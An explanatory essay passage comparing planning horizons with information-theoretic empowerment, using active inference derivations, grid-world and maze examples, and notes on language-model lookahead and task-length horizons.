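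This shows that the models made little use of the lookahead they wrote down, but it doesn't rule out lookahead they didn't write down. Leela looks ahead without writing anything, and a language model might do some of this too while writing about an immediate threat. The analysis also covers only one game and excludes the commercial models that reveal only summaries of their reasoning.

The difference in depth between people and language models is also less clear than it looks, because the two depths were measured differently. Chen and colleagues counted the moves that the language models wrote down, whereas the human range of four to six comes from a model fitted to people's choices, which gives lower values under a different stopping rule. Comparing how well short-sighted and deeper planning models predict choices is more informative, because it tests people and language models in a similar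 way. Even in that comparison, the human players had some experience of the game, and people playing an unfamiliar game for the first time also seem to look only one move ahead.

### Discounting and the length of tasks

The γ in this experiment works like a discount factor. A value near zero shows that a language model's estimates of later positions hardly affect its choice. It does not show that the model is impatient, because a win is worth the same whether it comes on the next move or ten moves later. Chen and colleagues suggest that giving those estimates little weight could even be sensible if they become unreliable further ahead.

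A researcher could measure discounting in the usual sense by asking a language model to choose between $100 today and various amounts in a year. If the model were indifferent between $100 today and $150 in a year, its implied discount factor would be 100/150, or about 0.67 per year. The model would not need to plan a year ahead to answer, because the question describes both outcomes. It might also be repeating patterns in what people have written about money, and it will not receive either amount. Its answers would measure how it responds to questions about delay, which may differ from how it acts when its own task has delayed results.

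AI researchers also use the word "horizon" for the length of task that a system can complete. They time skilled people on a range of tasks and find the task length at which the system succeeds, say, half the time. This measures success, not lookahead. Sorting a thousand receipts into categories could take a person all day, but each receipt requires only one decision. A chess puzzle might take only a minute but require looking seven moves ahead.

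Greater reliability alone can lengthen this horizon a great deal. Suppose a task consists of separate steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, since 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. At 99.9% reliability, it has an even chance of completing about 693, ten times as many, even if it still considers only one step at a time. Real systems can also notice and correct mistakes, which lets them finish long tasks without having foreseen the problems.

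## Planning horizon and empowerment horizon compared

Researchers also use "horizon" for how far ahead an agent's actions could make a difference, whether or not the agent plans that far ahead. The standard measure of this influence is empowerment. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) say it essentially measures the options available and visible to an organism.

For an agent in a given state, n-step empowerment is

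E_n = max I(A_1, …, A_n ; S_n),

where A_1 to A_n are the next n actions, S_n is the state they lead to, and I is the mutual information between the actions and that state. The maximum is over all probability distributions that someone could put on sequences of n actions. Many authors use the agent's later sensor reading in place of the state, which makes no difference when the agent can see the state directly.

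Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* that if each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. For example, an agent on an open grid that can move one square in any of four directions or stay put can reach five squares in one step, so its one-step empowerment is log 5.

| Steps (n) | Action sequences | Squares within reach | Empowerment |
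|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| 3 | 125 | 25 | 4.64 bits |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 bits |

Many sequences end on the same square, so the agent can reach far fewer squares than there are sequences. Walls reduce the number of reachable squares further. In a ten-by-ten maze that Salge and colleagues describe, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to between 11 and 46 squares.

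An agent that plans one step ahead has the same values in this table as one that plans three, because empowerment measures what actions could do, not what the agent considers. Salge and colleagues stress that the distribution that achieves the maximum differs from the one an agent follows when it acts. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise calls this maximizing distribution "a device for scoring the state", not a prediction of behavior.

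Empowerment depends on an agent's beliefs only if we choose to include them. In *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent believes they have. Two agents with the same beliefs have the same subjective empowerment, even if one plans further ahead than the other.

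### What each horizon covers

| | Planning horizon | Empowerment horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | The modeler, for a simulated agent; in an animal or person, we have to infer it | Whoever calculates the measure |
| What it ranges over | The policies the agent evaluates, usually with a score for every step | All possible sequences of n actions, usually with only the final state |
| Do preferences enter? | Yes, through the risk term | No |
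| Result | A choice between policies | A number of bits for each state |

The definition of empowerment can matter as much as the length of the horizon. *Goal Revelation* counts the whole path instead of only its end. On the open grid, each of the 125 three-step sequences produces a different path, so this definition gives 6.97 bits and the usual one gives 4.64. The paper's definition also lets later actions depend on what the agent has seen, whereas most work on empowerment uses fixed sequences. Sophisticated active inference differs from standard active inference in the same way.

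A longer empowerment horizon is not always more informative. Salge and colleagues consider 100-step empowerment in the ten-by-ten maze. The agent could reach every square from every other, so its empowerment would be log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits everywhere, the same at a dead end as at a crossroads. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because nothing in the world stands out to an all-powerful agent. A horizon can also be too short. A box that the agent could push has no effect on n-step empowerment if the agent can't reach it in n steps.

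The planning horizon and the empowerment horizon are more closely related when a designer builds an agent to seek empowerment. According to *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025), such an agent can increase its empowerment only by moving to states where it has more. It therefore has to predict what it could do from the states it might enter, so its own calculations include the empowerment horizon, n.

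### Influence and information

Expected free energy (risk plus ambiguity) also contains an information term, since it equals the negative of the sum of expected log preference and epistemic value. Epistemic value is the information an agent expects its observations to give about hidden states. Like empowerment, it is a mutual information, but between hidden states and observations rather than between actions and later states.

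A short derivation shows how they fit together. Take any probability distribution over policies π, and let the policy affect the observation o only through the hidden state s. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

I(s ; o) = I(π ; o) + I(s ; o | π).

The left side is everything the observation reveals about the state. The first term on the right comes from the agent's own choice of policy, and its largest possible value is empowerment over observations. The second term is the average epistemic value, the part the agent could not have predicted from its own plan. If the agent flips a switch with probability one half and the lamp always responds, the observation carries 1 bit of influence and no epistemic value. The observation has no influence but 1 bit of epistemic value if the agent looks at a tossed coin under every plan.

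Acting to gain information can still increase empowerment, as Wilson and colleagues show in a simplified version of the T-maze with a cue. Their agent plans only one step ahead and can go left, right or to the cue. At the start, each arm is equally likely to hold cheese or a shock, so going left and going right have the same predicted result and count as one action. The agent's one-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If it enters an arm, it is stuck with whatever it finds there, and its empowerment falls to zero. If it visits the cue, its three actions then lead to three different observations, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits.

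The visit changes only what the agent knows about the cheese's location. An observer who already knew where the cheese was would have calculated 1.585 bits at the start. The agent's planning depth is one in all of these situations, so it cannot explain the differences in empowerment.

Wilson and colleagues also warn that the result depends on what counts as an observation. A standard software version of the maze reports the agent's position as well as the reward and the cue. Every action then produces a different observation, so empowerment is at its maximum from the start. They suggest counting only the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about. Preferences would then affect empowerment only by selecting what to measure, because the agent would get the same score whether it loved or hated cheese.

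Preferences have a larger role in actual empowerment, which counts only the actions the agent would really take. In an example credited to Daniel Polani, a footballer could send the ball almost anywhere, but in front of an open goal, one who wants to score has only one option. Similarly, an agent that loves cheese will always visit the cue and then go to the cheese. Its actual empowerment is zero throughout because an action that is certain in advance carries no information, even though the agent still has a large effect on its future.

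### Why planning beyond the reach of influence doesn't show

Empowerment limits how much planning depth can change an agent's choices. The following is a derivation from the standard formulas, and none of these papers presents it as a result.

Suppose an agent compares policies of n actions each, and after the last action the world changes on its own. For each policy, the agent sums expected free energy over every step up to T, where T > n. The expected free energy at a step depends on the policy only through the predicted distribution over states at that step, because the preferences and the table linking states to observations are the same for every policy.

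Now suppose that at some step k, after the last action, the predicted distribution is the same under every policy. It will also be the same at every later step, because identical changes act on identical distributions. From k onward, each step adds the same amount to every policy's score. If these amounts add up to C, and G_before is the score from the steps before k, the softmax gives

Q(π) = exp(−G_before(π) − C) / Σ exp(−G_before(π′) − C) = exp(−G_before(π)) / Σ exp(−G_before(π′)).

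The factor exp(−C) appears in every term and cancels. An agent that stops planning just before step k therefore makes the same choice as it would if it planned a thousand steps further, however strong its preferences about those steps. For the same reason, the retired engineer's hope for her spacecraft did not affect her choices.

The choice among n-action policies can carry no information about the state at step k exactly when every policy predicts the same distribution over states at that step. Delayed empowerment measures the agent's influence by keeping the actions fixed and moving the observed state further into the future. The point where this influence reaches zero is also the point beyond which planning has no effect on which policy the agent chooses. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes earlier work that generalizes empowerment by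 varying this delay.

An agent's influence often fades gradually instead of stopping suddenly. Suppose a farmer can leave a gate open or shut, and every hour the wind flips it to the other position with probability 0.2. The farmer cares about the gate at only one later time, when the log preference is 3 for open and 0 for shut.

| Hours until it matters | Farmer's influence at that time | Probability of leaving it open |
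|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.28 bits | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.10 bits | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.03 bits | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.004 bits | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.00003 bits | 0.50 |

After ten hours, the farmer has almost no influence left, and the choice shows almost no sign of the preference. A log preference of 500 would still bring the probability of leaving the gate open ten hours ahead back to 0.95. But if a neighbor always shuts the gate at hour four, the farmer has no influence at all after that, and no preference about the gate at those later hours can affect the choice, however strong it is.

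The wind makes the farmer look impatient, as doubt about a delayed reward would. Each hour multiplies the difference between the two scores by 0.6, as a discount factor of 0.6 would on a windless day.

The result depends on the influence the agent has according to its own model, so a farmer who has never heard about the neighbor may still leave the gate open for the sake of tomorrow. The result also requires the agent's last action to come before the end of its planning horizon. In many simulations, extending the horizon adds actions, so the agent may always be able to affect the last step.

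Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, report a similar effect in a simulation. Their active inference agent dies when its energy runs out, and they tested penalties for dying of 0, 100 and about 1,382 units of expected free energy. When the agent's choices were nearly deterministic, it behaved almost identically under all three penalties. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote explain that the penalty then adds nearly the same amount to every action. When choices were more random, the penalty mattered a great deal, and an agent with no penalty for dying tended to starve.

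### When learning leaves a trace

The cancellation doesn't apply to actions that change only what the agent will know. Suppose a student has an envelope containing an exam result that is equally likely to be a pass or a fail. The predicted grade is the same whether or not the student opens the envelope. But an active inference agent values the information. If it prefers all outcomes equally, opening the envelope scores better by ln 2 = 0.69, so the agent opens it with probability 0.67 instead of 0.5.

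A student whose planning stopped before the envelope could be opened would have no such reason to fetch it. How far an agent plans can therefore affect its choices even when it cannot change the facts it is curious about. If "envelope open" is instead counted as part of the state, the student's actions do influence the state and the exception disappears. Either way, the later steps cancel only if every policy predicts the same states, the same observations and the same relation between them.

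### Influence without preference

The converse of the derivation fails, because an agent's influence can extend far into the future without affecting what it does. The agent on the open grid, for example, plans three steps ahead and has 4.64 bits of influence over where it ends up. If it knows the effects of its moves, always sees where it is, and likes every square equally, all 125 sequences have the same expected free energy, so the softmax gives each a probability of 0.8%. Planning four steps ahead would give the agent more influence but still no reason to go anywhere in particular.

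An outcome can affect the agent's choice through planning only if it falls within the agent's planning depth, depends on what the agent does, and matters to its preferences. Information is again the exception. If an agent shows no sign of caring about next year, any of these conditions could be missing. An observer who knows how the environment works can at least calculate the agent's influence, then look for evidence about planning and preferences only where that influence is substantial.

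### Empowerment inside an active inference agent

*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) separates the parts of active inference and shows that other objectives can replace expected free energy. An agent can keep its usual methods of inference and choose actions for the empowerment they lead to. It then has two horizons, because it selects n + 1 actions and scores them by the m-step empowerment it would have afterward.

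With n = 2 and m = 5, for example, the agent chooses three actions, but its model has to cover eight. The last five are possible actions that the agent doesn't commit to. Biehl and colleagues point out that such an agent cannot evaluate actions up to the end of its model's time horizon. The agent's temporal depth is therefore greater than the length of the plans it chooses between, though here the extra steps do affect its choice.

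Suppose this agent is in the corner of a large empty grid and chooses one action, scoring each option by the three-step empowerment that follows it. The agent could reach 10 squares in three steps from the corner, and 13 from either neighboring square. With empowerment in natural units, a softmax makes each action's probability proportional to the number of squares reachable after it. Two of the five actions lead out of the corner, so the agent leaves with probability 26/56, or 46%, compared with 40% if it chose at random, even though it has no goal anywhere on the grid. Biehl and colleagues treat preferences for particular outcomes as a separate term, which a modeler could add to empowerment or to any of the other objectives they discuss.

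*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) derives empowerment and information gain from one objective. The agent tries to reduce the difference between the actual distribution of its inputs and internal variables and a target distribution, which serves as both its model and its preferences. If the target captures how the inputs and internal variables depend on one another, reducing the difference also favors mutual information between them. This yields empowerment when the internal variables are actions and information gain when they are beliefs about states or about the model's parameters. An agent with both kinds of variable pursues both. The paper includes no experiments.

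Hafner and colleagues also note that "empowerment" began as a measure of how many options an agent keeps open and later included how much it uses them. This matters for a stronger claim about active inference, which Kiefer quotes from *Sophisticated Inference*, that empowerment is a special case of active inference when all policies are equally risky. On a grid where it always sees its position, the agent that likes every square equally meets this condition. If it starts in a corner, every plan has the same score, so it wanders at random, while an agent that seeks empowerment moves toward the middle. So the claim can't mean that an active inference agent without preferences will generally seek states with more options.

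Kiefer argues for a close relationship by a different route, but one step looks wrong. Kiefer writes the mutual information between policies and outcomes as the entropy of the policies minus the entropy of outcomes given a policy, whereas the standard formula starts with the entropy of the outcomes. The two formulas agree if each policy leads with certainty to a different outcome. But if two equally likely policies lead to the same certain outcome, Kiefer's formula gives 1 bit, even though the choice between them has no influence on the outcome. A looser comparison still holds, since both theories favor outcomes that are varied and also predictable in some respect.

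*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) also links free energy to empowerment. It reverses the sign of a regularization term that free energy minimization would reduce, so that the agent increases it instead. The two objectives therefore share a term, but an agent that increases it has a different aim from one that reduces it.

### Occupying the future

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) proposes another motive without specified goals. Under its maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to make its future paths as varied as possible. The agent's reward at each step is the entropy of its action choice plus a weighted amount for the entropy of what happens next, with later steps discounted. Because death allows only one action forever and so ends all further reward, the agent avoids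 it without any explicit preference for staying alive.

In a simulation with four rooms and a little food in each, the occupancy agent explored all four, whereas an agent that maximized food stayed near one source most of the time. When its energy ran low, the occupancy agent went almost directly to food. In another version, one room moved the agent at random regardless of what it did. An agent that valued unpredictable results could be drawn to this room or repelled by it, depending on how far ahead its discount factor made it look, even though its motive stayed the same.

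Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that agents based on empowerment or free energy tend to settle into nearly deterministic behavior. Kiefer replies that active inference also favors variety among policies if one includes the full process of inferring them, and that the experiments gave agents complete knowledge of their state, so ambiguity had no effect. Kiefer also questions the treatment of death. A dead organism decays, which increases entropy, so an agent that sought only entropy should find death attractive. It avoids death only because the model already separates the agent's actions from the rest of the world. This objection is strongest when the agent values varied states rather than varied actions, because a dead agent still can't vary its actions.

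The 2026 study by Mylonas and Moreno-Bote adds uncertainty about the state. Their agents live on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Food comes and goes, and an agent can tell whether a source has food only when the agent is at that source. The active inference agent has a low preference for running out of energy and is otherwise indifferent among states.

When its choices were nearly deterministic, this agent stayed beside one source and survived for an average of 4,883 steps. When its choices were much more random, it used both sources but survived for only 539 steps. At a setting where it lived about as long as the occupancy agent, it made 3.8 trips between the sources per thousand steps, compared with the other agent's 13.3. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect active inference agents to explore more widely in richer worlds, where the things they are uncertain about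 are not all in two corners.

The empowerment agent also stayed near one source. The researchers attribute this to its five-step horizon, as the other source was eight moves away. They did not try a horizon of ten steps because the agent would have had to consider about 9.8 million action sequences in every state instead of 3,125. The other two agents had a discount factor of 0.99, or an effective horizon of about 100 steps, so comparing them with the empowerment agent does not separate the effect of motive from the effect of horizon. But the active inference agent looked about twenty times as far ahead as the empowerment agent and still settled beside a single source. Its planning covered the other corner, but its preferences gave it little reason to go there.
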